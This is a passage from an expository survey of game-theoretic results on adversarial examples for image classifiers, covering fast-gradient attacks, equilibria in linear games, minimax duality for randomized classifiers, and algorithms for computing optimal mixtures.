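In the sum above, the defender's vector v and the attacker's perturbation appear in separate terms, so the attack that minimizes the last term also minimizes the whole sum, whatever v is. If any permitted attack changes the label at x, the fast gradient method changes it too. This holds for every point and every v, so it also holds on average when the defender draws v at random. The fast gradient method is therefore a best response to every defense. This makes it a dominant strategy, which neither player has in matching pennies.

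The defender can now take the fast gradient method as given. Let φ(v) be the share of the data whose robust set contains v. The vector v protects exactly this share, so the defender's utility is φ(v) − (1 − φ(v)) = 2φ(v) − 1. Drawing v at random yields an average of such values, which can't exceed the largest, so the defender does best with a vector v* that maximizes φ. Such a vector exists because the robust sets are closed and the ball of permitted vectors is compact. Together, v* and the fast gradient method form a pure equilibrium in which the attacker's utility is 1 − 2φ(v*).

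Pal and Vidal call their equilibrium defense "randomized smoothing", a name that usually refers to adding Gaussian noise. Their defender draws v uniformly from the maximizers of φ. But every maximizer gives the same guarantee, and they note that the defender can put all the probability on one. Unlike in matching pennies, randomizing doesn't help the defender here, because the attacker doesn't need to guess which v the defender chose.

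For example, in one dimension, let f(x) = x and ε = 1, with 60% of the data positive at 0.5 and 40% negative at −0.5. v protects the positive points if 0.5 + v − 1 ≥ 0, so their robust set is [0.5, 1]. By symmetry, the robust set of the negative points is [−1, −0.5].

| Defender's v | Share protected, φ(v) | Attacker's utility |
|---|---|---|
| from −1 to −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
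| from 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The defender plays any v from 0.5 to 1, and the attacker's utility is −0.2. Without a defense, the attacker would fool the classifier on every point.

Adding v to every input has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0 to −v. At v = 0.75, the threshold is −0.75 and the classifier labels both groups positive. It then misclassifies the negatives, which make up 40% of the data, even without an attack, whereas the original classifier labeled them correctly. The payoff excludes this loss because it only measures performance under attack. The same trade-off arises for any classifier that is linear everywhere, since a shift that moves one class away from the boundary moves the other toward it. A nonlinear classifier can have different gradients at different points, so a single vector may protect points of both classes.

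### Estimating the best vector from data

Finding v* exactly requires the full data distribution. With n sample points, the defender can instead maximize φₙ(v), the share of the sample that v protects. Each point gives one linear inequality in v, so maximizing φₙ means satisfying as many of these inequalities as possible. One of the paper's reviewers noted that this problem is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Pal and Vidal use gradient descent on a smoother objective, which may not find the best vector.

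They also bound the error that comes from using a sample. The n inequalities cut the space of vectors into regions, and all vectors in one region protect the same sample points. In two dimensions there are at most (n² + n + 2)/2 regions, and in m dimensions the number grows no faster than nᵐ. A standard result in learning theory turns this count into a bound on the largest difference between φₙ and φ:

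E[ sup over v of |φₙ(v) − φ(v)| ] ≤ 4√(m log n / n).

If the vector chosen from the sample maximizes φₙ, the share of the data it protects falls short of φ(v*) by at most twice this difference. The bound goes to zero as n grows, but slowly for images. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and two digits together have about 12,000 training images. The right side is then about 3.1, which is uninformative because the difference can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 0.1 would take about 92 million images. Pal and Vidal report that the estimate converges faster in their experiments.

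### What the image experiments measure

Pal and Vidal trained a small convolutional network on each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST and each of the 45 in Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They compared the fast gradient method with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten gradient steps and brings the point back within the budget after each one. Their main measure is "approximate accuracy", the share of images that keep their label when the linear approximation at each image replaces the network. For the digits 0 and 1, they also give the network's own accuracy. All figures are percentages, and those for all pairs are averages.

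| Attack | Defense | MNIST, all pairs, approximate | Fashion-MNIST, all pairs, approximate | Digits 0 and 1, approximate | Digits 0 and 1, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| fast gradient | none | 53.3 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
| fast gradient | vector v | 71.2 | 67.4 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| PGD | none | 71.9 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 47.7 |
| PGD | vector v | 94.0 | 90.3 | 99.1 | 75.1 |

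The approximate accuracies agree with the theorem. The fast gradient method lowers them more than PGD does, with or without the defense, and the defense raises them against both attacks. This is weak support, because approximate accuracy is computed on the linear model for which the theorem proves the fast gradient method optimal.

The last column reverses the order of the attacks. On the real network, PGD lowers accuracy to 47.7% and the fast gradient method lowers it to 63.0%. PGD also does more damage when the defense is in place. If the network were linear within 2ε of the images, the last two columns would be the same. For PGD without a defense, they differ by 37.9 percentage points, so the assumption fails for many of these images.

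The vector v still raised the true accuracy by 32.6 points against the fast gradient method and by 27.4 against PGD. But both attacks were computed as though the defender added nothing. That makes no difference in the linear model, where the best attack doesn't depend on v. On a real network, an attacker who knows v can include it when running PGD, so 75.1% probably overstates the protection.

### Objections to the assumptions

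The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) published the paper's four reviews, two of which favored rejection. Several objections concern local linearity. Pal and Vidal argue that the places where flat pieces of the boundary meet have zero volume, so data should rarely lie near them. A reviewer replied that little follows from this about the size of the region within a fixed distance of such places. For example, a grid of points spaced 2ε apart in a plane has no area, but every point of the plane lies within 2ε of the grid. According to the reviewer, Pal and Vidal acknowledged in their rebuttal that the size of this region was an open research question.

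Another reviewer described a failure that occurs even when the pieces don't meet. Suppose two parallel boundaries are less than 2ε apart, with one class between them and the other class on both sides. A point in the strip can't be at least ε away from both boundaries, so no vector protects it. The linear approximation doesn't capture this because it includes only one boundary.

To support the assumption, Pal and Vidal reproduce plots in which the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network looks nearly straight around random images. Each plot shows a two-dimensional slice, spanned by the gradient and one random direction, and extends only to ε. The theorem needs flatness up to 2ε in every direction, including those an attacker would search for. The gap between true and approximate accuracy counts against the assumption, and it is better evidence than the plots because it compares the two models on actual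 attacks.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the game is realistic. One couldn't imagine a case where the defender may change only the image, not the network's weights. Another considered it a reasonable model of defenses that process the input before classifying it. Two reviewers objected to the constant vector, because a defender can use the position of the perturbed input even without knowing its label. A median filter, for instance, changes each image differently.

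Allowing this changes the best attack. In the one-dimensional case, the fast gradient method swaps the two groups, moving the positives to −0.5 and the negatives to 0.5. A defender who sees the perturbed input could add 1 at −0.5 and subtract 1 at 0.5, and make no errors. The attacker would do better to move both groups to 0, where the defender can't tell them apart and must misclassify at least 40% of the data. The constant vector v = 1 still limits the errors to 40%, so it forms a pure equilibrium with this new attack. But the fast gradient method is no longer dominant, because the defender's move now depends on the attacker's.

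Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, tested a defense that slightly perturbs each input to increase the sum of the losses for all classes. Networks trained on adversarial examples tend to have a flatter loss for the true class than for the others, so the perturbation mostly weakens the false predictions. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a leading network from 66.16% to 72.66% against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, while random noise raised it only to 67.76%. The attacks targeted the network without the added step, so these numbers have the same weakness as those of Pal and Vidal. With an ordinarily trained network, accuracy against AutoAttack rose only from 0 to 1.25%.

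### A defender who chooses the weights of a linear classifier

The fast gradient method is dominant because the defender can't change the gradient of f. If the defender can choose the gradient's direction, the best attack depends on that choice. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that a linear version of this game still has a pure equilibrium.

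Labels y are +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx, where w is a list of weights, one for each feature of the input. Given the label, the features are independent of each other, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The attacker adds δ(x, y), which may change every feature by up to ε. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| > ε and non-robust otherwise, so the attacker can move the mean of a non-robust feature to zero or past it. The defender minimizes, and the attacker maximizes,

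E[ max(0, 1 − y wᵀ(x + δ(x, y))) ] + (κ/2)‖w‖².

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero for points classified correctly with a margin of at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. The second term penalizes large weights, with strength κ > 0.

For a fixed w, an optimal attack moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which is −yε · sign(w). But this attack can push the mean of a non-robust feature past zero. The feature then predicts the label with the opposite sign, so the defender can do better by reversing the feature's weight, just as a defender could do better by reversing labels in the Gaussian example with a penalty.

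Balcan and colleagues therefore construct an equilibrium with a smaller attack. The attacker moves the means of the robust features toward zero by ε and those of the non-robust features exactly to zero. A non-robust feature now has the same mean in both classes, so giving it weight only adds noise. This noise can't lower the expected loss, because the hinge loss is convex and the features are independent. The second term of the objective makes any nonzero weight on such a feature strictly worse, so the defender's best response puts zero weight on all of them. It also never reverses the sign of a robust feature's weight. The attacker then has no reason to change the attack, because it already moves the robust features as far as possible and the others no longer affect the loss.

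For example, let x₁ = y, x₂ = 0.3y, ε = 0.5 and κ = 0.5. The second feature is non-robust. The attack moves the features to 0.5y and 0, and the defender's best response is w = (1, 0), which gives a payoff of 0.75. The defender would give x₂ a weight of −0.4 if the attacker moved it by the full 0.5, to −0.2y, and a weight of 0.6 if the attacker left it alone. The defender ignores x₂ only when the attack moves it to zero.

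The equilibrium classifier is unique, although the attack may not be. Suppose (δ, w) and (δ′, w′) are both equilibria. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so w and w′ are both best responses to δ. But the second term makes the defender's objective strictly convex, so δ has only one best response, and w = w′. Every equilibrium therefore has the classifier found above, which puts zero weight on non-robust features. Balcan and colleagues call the equilibrium robust in this sense.

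Robustness of this kind can reduce accuracy. In one experiment by Balcan and colleagues, a single robust feature agrees with the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features each have mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.01. The sum of the non-robust features has mean 20y and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so together they identify the label almost perfectly. With ε = 0.02, the attacker can move that mean to −20y. Balcan and colleagues trained one classifier by substituting the attacker's best response into the defender's objective and minimizing it, which gives the equilibrium classifier. Its accuracy was 70% with and without an attack. Alternating best responses, where each player replies to the other's latest move, is not guaranteed to converge in this game. Here it produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unperturbed data and 0% under attack.

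The definition of a robust feature depends only on means, a limitation that Balcan and colleagues discuss. Two classes can have the same mean for a feature but distributions too different in shape for the attacker to make them look alike. The equilibrium classifier doesn't use such a feature, although a nonlinear classifier might be able to use it safely. Conversely, a feature whose means are 2.1ε apart can count as robust even if the attacker can make its two distributions almost coincide. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), a paper on why robust training overfits, describes the existing equilibrium analyses of adversarial training as limited to toy models, such as linear ones.

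### How a penalty changes the linear game

Balcan and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the nonexistence theorem of Pinot and colleagues to the latter's penalty, which stops an attacker from making moves that don't change a prediction. The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues find depends on such moves. The attacker keeps the non-robust features at mean zero even though the defender gives them no weight, which keeps the defender from using them.

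In the example with two features, the equilibrium with w = (1, 0) disappears under any penalty on the Euclidean distance the attacker moves. The attacker would stop moving x₂ as soon as its weight was zero, and the defender would then start using it. Another equilibrium can take its place. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of distance, the attacker moves x₁ by 0.5 and x₂ by about 0.276, and the defender's weights are about 1 and 0.048. The small weight on x₂ is just enough for the attacker to keep moving it, and this leaves just enough of x₂ for the defender to keep using it.

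A penalty alone doesn't rule out a pure equilibrium. The games also differ in their losses and in the classifiers they allow. With the hinge loss and a linear classifier, both players can make small adjustments until neither gains from changing further. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, the 0–1 loss makes the attacker's gain jump at the decision boundary, and the defender can relabel a small ball without affecting any other region.

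## Mixed equilibria when both players may randomize

Restricting the defender to linear classifiers is one way to obtain an equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues instead let the defender use any mixture of classifiers from a given family and let the attacker spread the data at one point over several perturbations. The duality gap is then zero for any parametrized family, such as the neural networks of one architecture. How much the defender gains from mixing depends on the family.

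### The distributions an attacker can reach

Let Aε(P) be the set of distributions that an attacker who uses couplings can produce from the data distribution P within the budget ε. The duality proof needs this set to be convex and compact.

The set of distributions the attacker can produce from P is convex. Suppose one coupling turns P into Q₁ and another turns P into Q₂, each moving mass no farther than ε. At each point, the attacker can follow the first with probability t and the second with probability 1 − t. This produces tQ₁ + (1 − t)Q₂ and still moves no mass farther than ε. An attacker limited to maps can't always do this, because a map sends all the mass at a point to the same place.

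Compactness here refers to weak convergence, in which a sequence of distributions converges to Q if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under Q. The set of attacks is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a permitted attack. Meunier and colleagues first show that, for any δ > 0, some compact region contains all but a share δ of the original data, so after any attack, all but δ of the data lie within ε of that region. If closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are in ℝᵈ, this larger region is compact too, and Prokhorov's theorem guarantees a convergent subsequence. The limit stays within the budget because the couplings also converge along a subsequence and the constraint d(x, x′) ≤ ε includes moves of exactly ε.

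Several earlier papers used a different set of distributions, which limits only the average distance the data move, so an attacker can move a few points very far. To enforce the budget at every point, Meunier and colleagues use a transport cost that is zero for a permitted move and infinite for any other.

### Adversarial risk as a linear problem

The adversarial risk of a mixture μ is

Rε(μ) = max over Q in Aε(P) of R(μ, Q).

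This formula replaces the original's separate supremum at every data point with a single maximum over a convex set. R(μ, Q) is linear in Q, because it is an average over Q, and also linear in μ, so Rε(μ) is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex in μ.

The loss has to be nonnegative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Boundedness ensures that averaging the loss over the mixture μ preserves upper semicontinuity. An upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum on a compact ball, so every data point has a worst perturbation. An attack is optimal against μ exactly when it almost surely moves each data point to one of its worst perturbations.

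### Why the duality gap is zero

Meunier and colleagues apply Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem, which requires only one player's strategy set to be compact. For this game, a direct proof is short and shows where each hypothesis is used.

Let V be the infimum of Rε(μ) over all mixtures, and let c be any number below V. For each mixture μ, let K(μ) be the set of attacks that give μ a risk of at least c. The goal is to find one attack in all of these sets.

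Start with finitely many mixtures μ₁, …, μₙ, and suppose that no attack belongs to all of K(μ₁), …, K(μₙ). Each attack Q produces a list of n risks, R(μ₁, Q), …, R(μₙ, Q). Because Aε(P) is convex and the risk is linear in Q, these lists form a convex set in ℝⁿ. By assumption, this set contains no list whose entries are all at least c. The lists with all entries at least c also form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates the two. Its coefficients can't be negative, because the entries in the second set can be as large as one likes. Scaled to add up to 1, they are probabilities p₁, …, pₙ with

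p₁R(μ₁, Q) + … + pₙR(μₙ, Q) ≤ c for every Q in Aε(P).

The left side is the risk of a new mixture that uses μ₁ with probability p₁, μ₂ with probability p₂, and so on. This mixture has an adversarial risk of at most c, but no mixture has an adversarial risk below V. This contradiction shows that any finite number of the sets K(μ) share an attack.

Each K(μ) is closed because R(μ, Q) is upper semicontinuous in Q. In a compact space, if every finite subcollection of a family of closed sets has a common point, then the whole family does. So some attack gives every mixture a risk of at least c. Letting c rise to V and using compactness again, we get an attack Q* that gives every mixture a risk of at least V. An attacker who commits first can therefore guarantee a risk of V, and by weak duality they can't guarantee more.

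The proof uses only one property of the defender's strategies, that a combination of finitely many mixtures is again a mixture. It never takes a limit of mixtures, so the family of classifiers can be infinite and a network's weights can be unbounded.

The argument also extends to the penalized attacker of Pinot and colleagues. The attacker chooses a coupling, and the payoff is the risk minus λ times the expected cost of the attacker's moves. This payoff is still linear in the attacker's choice, and it is still upper semicontinuous because both penalties meet the cost condition in the theorem of García Trillos and colleagues. Their theorem lets the defender use any measurable randomized classifier, but the penalized game has no duality gap even if the defender is limited to mixtures from one family.

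### When the equilibrium is exact

The proof always yields an optimal attack Q*, but it does not yield an optimal mixture. By the definition of an infimum, for every δ > 0 there is a mixture whose adversarial risk is within δ of V. This mixture and Q* form a δ-approximate equilibrium.

An exact equilibrium requires a mixture that attains V. Such a mixture always exists if the family is finite. A mixture of L classifiers is then a list of L probabilities, and the adversarial risk is continuous on the compact set of such lists, so it attains its minimum. For infinite families, Meunier and colleagues assume that the set of parameters θ is compact and that the loss at each labeled point is lower semicontinuous in θ, which means the loss at θ never exceeds the limit of the losses at parameters approaching θ. The mixtures then form a weakly compact set on which the adversarial risk attains its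 minimum.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the duality theorem to a slightly different game with a finite data set, where the attacker chooses a separate distribution of perturbations around each data point. The paper takes its conditions on the loss, as a function of the input, from Meunier and colleagues. These conditions ensure that there is no duality gap, but an exact equilibrium also requires that an optimal mixture of classifiers exists.

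Without mixing, an equilibrium needs stronger assumptions. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a learner who picks a single parameter θ. If the parameter set is compact, the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the learner commits first and does as well as possible. For a Nash equilibrium, the paper also assumes that the loss is convex in θ. A learner who can mix doesn't need this assumption, because the risk is linear in μ even if the loss isn't convex in θ.

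### The 0–1 loss of a neural network

For a two-class network with score f_θ(x), Meunier and colleagues define the 0–1 loss as 1 when y·f_θ(x) ≤ 0. Counting a score of zero as an error makes the loss upper semicontinuous in x, as the duality theorem requires. The score is also continuous in the weights θ, so the loss is upper semicontinuous in θ, but the result on exact equilibria requires lower semicontinuity in θ.

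The two properties conflict even in simple cases. Multiplying all the weights and biases in a network's last layer by any s > 0 leaves the predictions unchanged, but at s = 0 the score is zero everywhere and every point counts as an error. The loss at a correctly classified point therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when s reaches 0, which violates lower semicontinuity.

The same conflict arises whenever the set of permitted weights is connected and some of these weights classify a labeled point correctly while others do not. The weights that misclassify the point form a closed set because ties count as errors. If the loss were lower semicontinuous, the weights that classify the point correctly would also form a closed set. A connected set can't be divided into two disjoint nonempty closed sets, so lower semicontinuity fails for every labeled point on which the networks disagree.

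An exact equilibrium can fail to exist in such a case. Suppose half of the data points are positive and all lie at 1, while the other half are negative and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.25. The defender chooses a threshold t between 0 and 2 and labels points above t positive. A point exactly at t counts as an error. Suppose the attacker moves the positives to 0.75 and every negative 0.25 to the right.

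| Threshold | Risk under this attack |
|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 0.375 |
| t = 0.7 | 0.275 |
| t = 0.74 | 0.255 |
| t = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| t above 0.75 | at least 0.5 |

For t between 0.25 and 0.75, the risk is (1.25 − t)/2, and no other attack produces a higher risk against such a threshold. The risk approaches 0.25 as t approaches 0.75, but at 0.75 the positives land on the boundary. Under this attack, every threshold has a risk above 0.25, and therefore so does every mixture of thresholds. The value of the game is 0.25, and no mixture attains it.

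Counting ties as correct would make t = 0.75 optimal here, but the loss would no longer be upper semicontinuous in x, and the duality proof would fail. The tie convention matters little in practice, since t = 0.74 comes within 0.005 of the game's value. On a computer, weights and pixels can take only finitely many values, so both players have finitely many pure strategies, and von Neumann's theorem guarantees an exact mixed equilibrium.

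### The three-point example and the choice of family

In the three-point example, f₁ and f₂ each have adversarial risk 1, and their even mixture has 3/4. To check that this mixture is part of an equilibrium, let the defender use f₁ with probability p. The attacker moves all the positives to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. They send a share q of the negatives to −1, where only f₁ is wrong, and the rest to +1, where only f₂ is. The risk is

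1/2 + 1/2 · [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

If q = 1/2, the bracket equals 1/2 whatever p is, so the defender gains nothing by changing p. If p = 1/2, it equals 1/2 whatever q is, so the attacker gains nothing by changing q. The pair p = q = 1/2 is therefore an equilibrium with a risk of 3/4. The attacker has to randomize too, because if they send all the negatives to +1, the defender can switch to f₁ and lower the risk to 1/2.

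The duality theorem also implies that the defender's gain from mixing equals the duality gap that remains when the defender must choose a single classifier. Once the attacker has committed to a distribution, the defender gains nothing by mixing, because an average of risks is never below the smallest of them. An attacker who moves first can therefore force the same risk whether or not the defender may mix, and by the theorem this risk is the lowest adversarial risk of any mixture. In the example, the gain and the gap are both 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

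In other families this gap can be zero. Meunier and colleagues infer from their theorem that randomizing could substantially improve robustness, but the theorem is also consistent with no improvement. In an example from their appendix, the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, so the classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class has zero adversarial risk, and no mixture can do better.

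The gain in the three-point example also disappears if the defender may use a constant classifier, which has an adversarial risk of 1/2, compared with 3/4 for drawing f₁ or f₂ at random. The defender can build a constant classifier from the given pair by averaging their scores, −x − 1/2 for f₁ and x − 1/2 for f₂. The average is −1/2 everywhere, so the resulting deterministic classifier always predicts "negative".

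The attacker can move all the positives to 0 and leave the negatives there. The two classes are equally common, so every classifier, deterministic or randomized, has an error rate of 1/2 under this attack, and none can guarantee a lower one. This agrees with a result of Pydi and Jog, who prove that the lowest adversarial risk for two equally common classes is (1 − D)/2, where D is the smallest share of the positives left over when positives are paired with negatives at most 2ε away. In this example, all the positives are within 1 of the negatives and 2ε is 2, so D = 0 and the lowest risk is 1/2.

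The best attack also changes with the family. Against mixtures of f₁ and f₂, the attacker puts the positives at 0 and splits the negatives between −1 and +1. A classifier that labels points positive only between −1/2 and 1/2 makes no errors against this attack. So the value of 3/4 and the attack that guarantees it depend on the choice of f₁ and f₂, and don't measure how hard the data are to classify. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a general condition for a mixture to beat every classifier in its family.

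The theorem of Meunier and colleagues is compatible with the pure equilibrium of Pydi and Jog because the two results give the defender different choices. Meunier and colleagues let the defender randomize over any parametrized family of classifiers, which makes the set of choices convex. In Pydi and Jog's game, the defender can choose any decision region but can't randomize. Fan's theorem doesn't apply there because the midpoint of two regions is not a region, so Pydi and Jog prove their result by other means.

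### An attack fixed before the classifier is seen

The optimal attack Q* gives every classifier in the family a risk of at least V. An attacker can compute Q* from the data and the family without querying the target. Because the gap is zero, this attacker does at least as well against every classifier as a fully informed attacker does against the best mixture. The attacker may still do worse against a weaker target than a fully informed attacker would. In the three-point example, the split attack gives f₁ a risk of 3/4, while an attacker who knew the target was f₁ could reach 1.

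In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), Bose, Gidel and colleagues used this idea to design attacks. Their attacker knows the family that the target belongs to, for example its architecture, and has data similar to its training data, but cannot query it. A generator g(x, y, z) turns an input x with label y and random noise z into a perturbed input within ε of x. The noise lets the generator send the same input to different places, as a coupling does. The generator plays against a representative classifier from the family:

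max over g of min over f of E[ ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ],

where ℓ is the training loss. A generator that attains this maximum guarantees at least that loss against every member of the family, simply by the definition of the formula. The theorem in the paper adds that the maximum and minimum can trade places, so the guarantee equals the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier in the family can achieve.

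The theorem of Bose and colleagues assumes a convex loss, a convex family of classifiers, and a generator that can produce every permitted perturbation. Like Meunier and colleagues, they use Fan's theorem with compactness on the attacker's side. Under a convex loss, the defender can average classifiers' outputs instead of drawing one classifier at random. But networks of a fixed architecture don't form a convex family, and Bose and colleagues say they do not prove the result for neural networks. Probability distributions over these networks do form a convex set, so the theorem of Meunier and colleagues gives the corresponding guarantee for randomized networks, including under the 0–1 loss.

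Bose and colleagues also apply their theorem to the family of all measurable classifiers. Their proof for this family has a gap, because Fan's theorem requires the expected loss to be upper semicontinuous in the attack, and this can fail when the classifier is discontinuous. The gap does not affect inputs that take finitely many values, such as digital images, which the proof treats separately.

The optimal attack has a simple form for linear classifiers with the logistic loss when the attacker may change each feature by up to ε. The best weights w* minimize

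E[ log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁)) ],

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If none of these weights is zero, the optimal attack moves x to x − yε · sign(w*). This attack uses no noise, and with w* it forms a pure equilibrium. The condition excludes the situation that Balcan and colleagues analyzed, where the best classifier ignores a feature and the attack has to keep that feature uninformative. A weight of zero has no sign for the attack to follow.

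For general families of classifiers, Bose and colleagues describe the optimal attack using F-entropy, the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any classifier in the family F can reach on the attacked data. The optimal attack produces the reachable distribution with the highest F-entropy. Enlarging F never raises the F-entropy of a given distribution. In the three-point example, the split attack leaves no uncertainty about the label for a classifier that can use any decision region, while moving everything to 0 leaves the greatest possible uncertainty. Bose and colleagues show that the best attack also depends on the classifier family for a standard data set of two interlocking crescents. Against linear classifiers, the best attack shifts each class as a whole, but against polynomial ones it pushes the tips of the crescents toward each other.

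On CIFAR-10, they trained a neural network as the generator and compared it with four existing transfer attacks. When the target had a known architecture but different training data, their attack succeeded on 87.0% of images, compared with 84.0% for the best alternative. The advantage was larger when the architecture was unknown. With a VGG-16 network as the substitute and DenseNet-121 networks as targets, their attack produced an error rate of 94.1%, while the best alternative produced 64.1%. Against a public adversarially trained network, their attack raised the error rate from 12.9% to only 21.6%, though the other attacks reached at most 17.2%.

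These results don't test the worst-case guarantee directly, because the trained generator only approximates an optimal one. Bose and colleagues also changed the game to get their strongest attacks, adding a term that rewards the representative classifier for accuracy on unperturbed data. They did so because most real targets are trained on such data, and an attack tuned to the most robust classifier in a family is somewhat less effective against them.

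## Computing an optimal mixture and testing it

The duality theorem shows that some mixture comes arbitrarily close to the value of the game, but not how to find it. If the list of classifiers is fixed and finite, the defender only has to choose their probabilities, and Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for this. Both algorithms and the experiments on trained mixtures depend on good attacks against the mixture, and some early results were too optimistic because the attacks were weak.

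### Adversarial risk as a function of the weights

Suppose the defender has L classifiers and uses the k-th with probability pₖ. At a given data point, each perturbation fools some set of the classifiers, and the error probability is the sum of their probabilities pₖ. The attacker picks the perturbation with the largest sum. Adversarial risk is convex in the probabilities pₖ, so any local minimum is also global.

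In the three-point example, a defender who uses f₁ with probability p has an adversarial risk of 1/2 + 1/2 · max(p, 1 − p), which is V-shaped in p and lowest at p = 1/2. In general, the graph of the risk consists of linear pieces that meet where the attacker switches to a different perturbation. A linear program would give the best weights if the defender knew, for every data point, which sets of classifiers a single perturbation can fool, but finding those perturbations is the hard part.

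### The oracle algorithm

The first algorithm assumes an oracle that returns a best attack, or nearly one, against any mixture. Let M be the largest possible loss (1 for the 0–1 loss) and T the planned number of rounds. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights, pₖ = 1/L.
2. Ask the oracle for an attack on the current mixture.
3. Compute the average loss eₖ of each classifier on the attacked data.
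4. Subtract η · eₖ from each weight, where η = 2/(M√(LT)).
5. Replace the result with the nearest list of probabilities and return to step 2.

If the attack stays fixed, the risk is a linear function of the weights, with the losses eₖ as coefficients. The true adversarial risk equals this function at the current weights and is never below it elsewhere, since the attacker could always keep the old attack. The list of losses is therefore a subgradient, which plays the role of a gradient for functions with kinks, and it shows which way to move the weights.

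For example, f₁ and f₂ from the three-point example could start with weights 0.8 and 0.2. If T = 50, then η = 0.2. The best attack moves the positives to 0 and the negatives to −1, which gives f₁ a loss of 1 and f₂ a loss of 1/2. Step 4 lowers the weights to 0.6 and 0.1, and step 5 adds 0.15 to each, giving 0.75 and 0.25. After six rounds, the weights are equal. One weight may then alternate between 0.5 and 0.45, so the guarantee applies to the best round, not the last.

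Suppose that under the oracle's attack, every classifier's average loss is within δ of its loss under a best response. Then the adversarial risk in the best round exceeds the minimum by at most

2δ + 2M√L / √T.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and an optimal list of weights. Each step lowers this squared distance by at least 2η times the amount by which the excess risk is above 2δ, and raises it by at most η²LM². If the excess risk stayed large for all T rounds, the squared distance would become negative, which is impossible.

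With ten classifiers, the 0–1 loss and an exact oracle, the bound is 2√10/√T, so 16,000 rounds are enough for an error of 0.05 and 400,000 for an error of 0.01. In each round, the oracle has to attack the whole training set. The bound is somewhat loose because it allows a squared starting distance of 4, while equal weights are always at a squared distance below 1 from the optimum. Halving the step size therefore halves the bound, and 4,000 rounds are enough for an error of 0.05.

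A weaker condition on the oracle is also enough. Its attack only needs to achieve a risk within δ of the maximum against the current mixture, even if the individual losses differ a lot from those under a best response. The same proof then works with δ in place of 2δ.

Even this weaker oracle may be intractable. Meunier and colleagues note that finding a best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. If a positive point is at 0 and classifier k labels x by the sign of θₖᵀx, the attacker wants a direction that gives as many classifiers as possible a negative score. This is the same problem as finding a linear classifier with the fewest errors on the points θ₁, …, θ_L, which is known to be NP-hard. (Only strictly negative scores can count as errors here, because if ties counted, every classifier would already be wrong at 0.) For neural networks, researchers replace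 the oracle with a method such as PGD, so δ is unknown.

### Smoothing the attacker's choice

Subgradient steps are slow because the risk has bends. The second algorithm smooths them by charging the attacker for concentrating on a few perturbations. At each data point, the attacker chooses a distribution over the ball of radius ε and pays τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, a measure of how far it is from uniform. If g(x′) is the mixture's expected loss at x′, the attacker's best payoff is

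τ · log( average over x′ in the ball of exp(g(x′)/τ) ).

This approaches the maximum of g as τ goes to zero. Suppose 1% of the ball consists of perturbations that fool the mixture with probability 1/2, and the rest never fool it. The true maximum is 0.5. The formula gives 0.091 for τ = 0.1, 0.454 for τ = 0.01 and 0.495 for τ = 0.001.

The smoothed risk is still convex in the weights. The error of an accelerated gradient method shrinks as 1/T² instead of 1/√T, although the constant grows as τ shrinks. The algorithm no longer needs an oracle, because it estimates the average over the ball from m random points.

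This introduces a sampling error and a smoothing error. The bound on the sampling error grows like M · exp(M/τ) · √(log L / m). With M = 1, L = 10 and τ = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, bringing it down to 0.05 would take about 450 billion samples per data point. A larger τ lowers this bound but increases the smoothing error. If perturbations whose loss is within β of the maximum make up at least a share C of the ball, the smoothing error is at most 2τ · log(1/C) + β. For images, C can be extremely small, since random noise rarely fools a network that a deliberate attack fools easily. In their image experiments, Meunier and colleagues therefore replaced the random points with five short runs of PGD per image, which the sampling bound doesn't cover.

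Both algorithms were tested on synthetic data in the plane. The negatives follow a standard Gaussian around the origin, and the positives are split equally between Gaussians around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The defender has ten random linear classifiers, each with a training error below 0.4 before any attack. The attacker tries 1,000 random points in the ball around each data point and keeps the worst one for the defender. Both algorithms converged, and the smoothed one approached the oracle's solution as τ went to zero. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once ε was above 2.

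That gain is little evidence that randomness is valuable in this task. Every positive is a negative shifted by exactly 3, so an attacker with ε = 1.5 can move both classes halfway and make them identical. For ε ≥ 1.5, no classifier, deterministic or randomized, has an adversarial risk below 1/2, and a constant classifier attains 1/2. The ten classifiers don't include a constant one, because its training error of about 0.5 is above the limit. As in the three-point example, the mixture compensates for a classifier missing from the family.

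### Boosted Adversarial Training

Optimizing the mixture's weights helps little if the classifiers all fail on the same perturbations. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so a useful mixture needs networks trained to fail on different perturbations.

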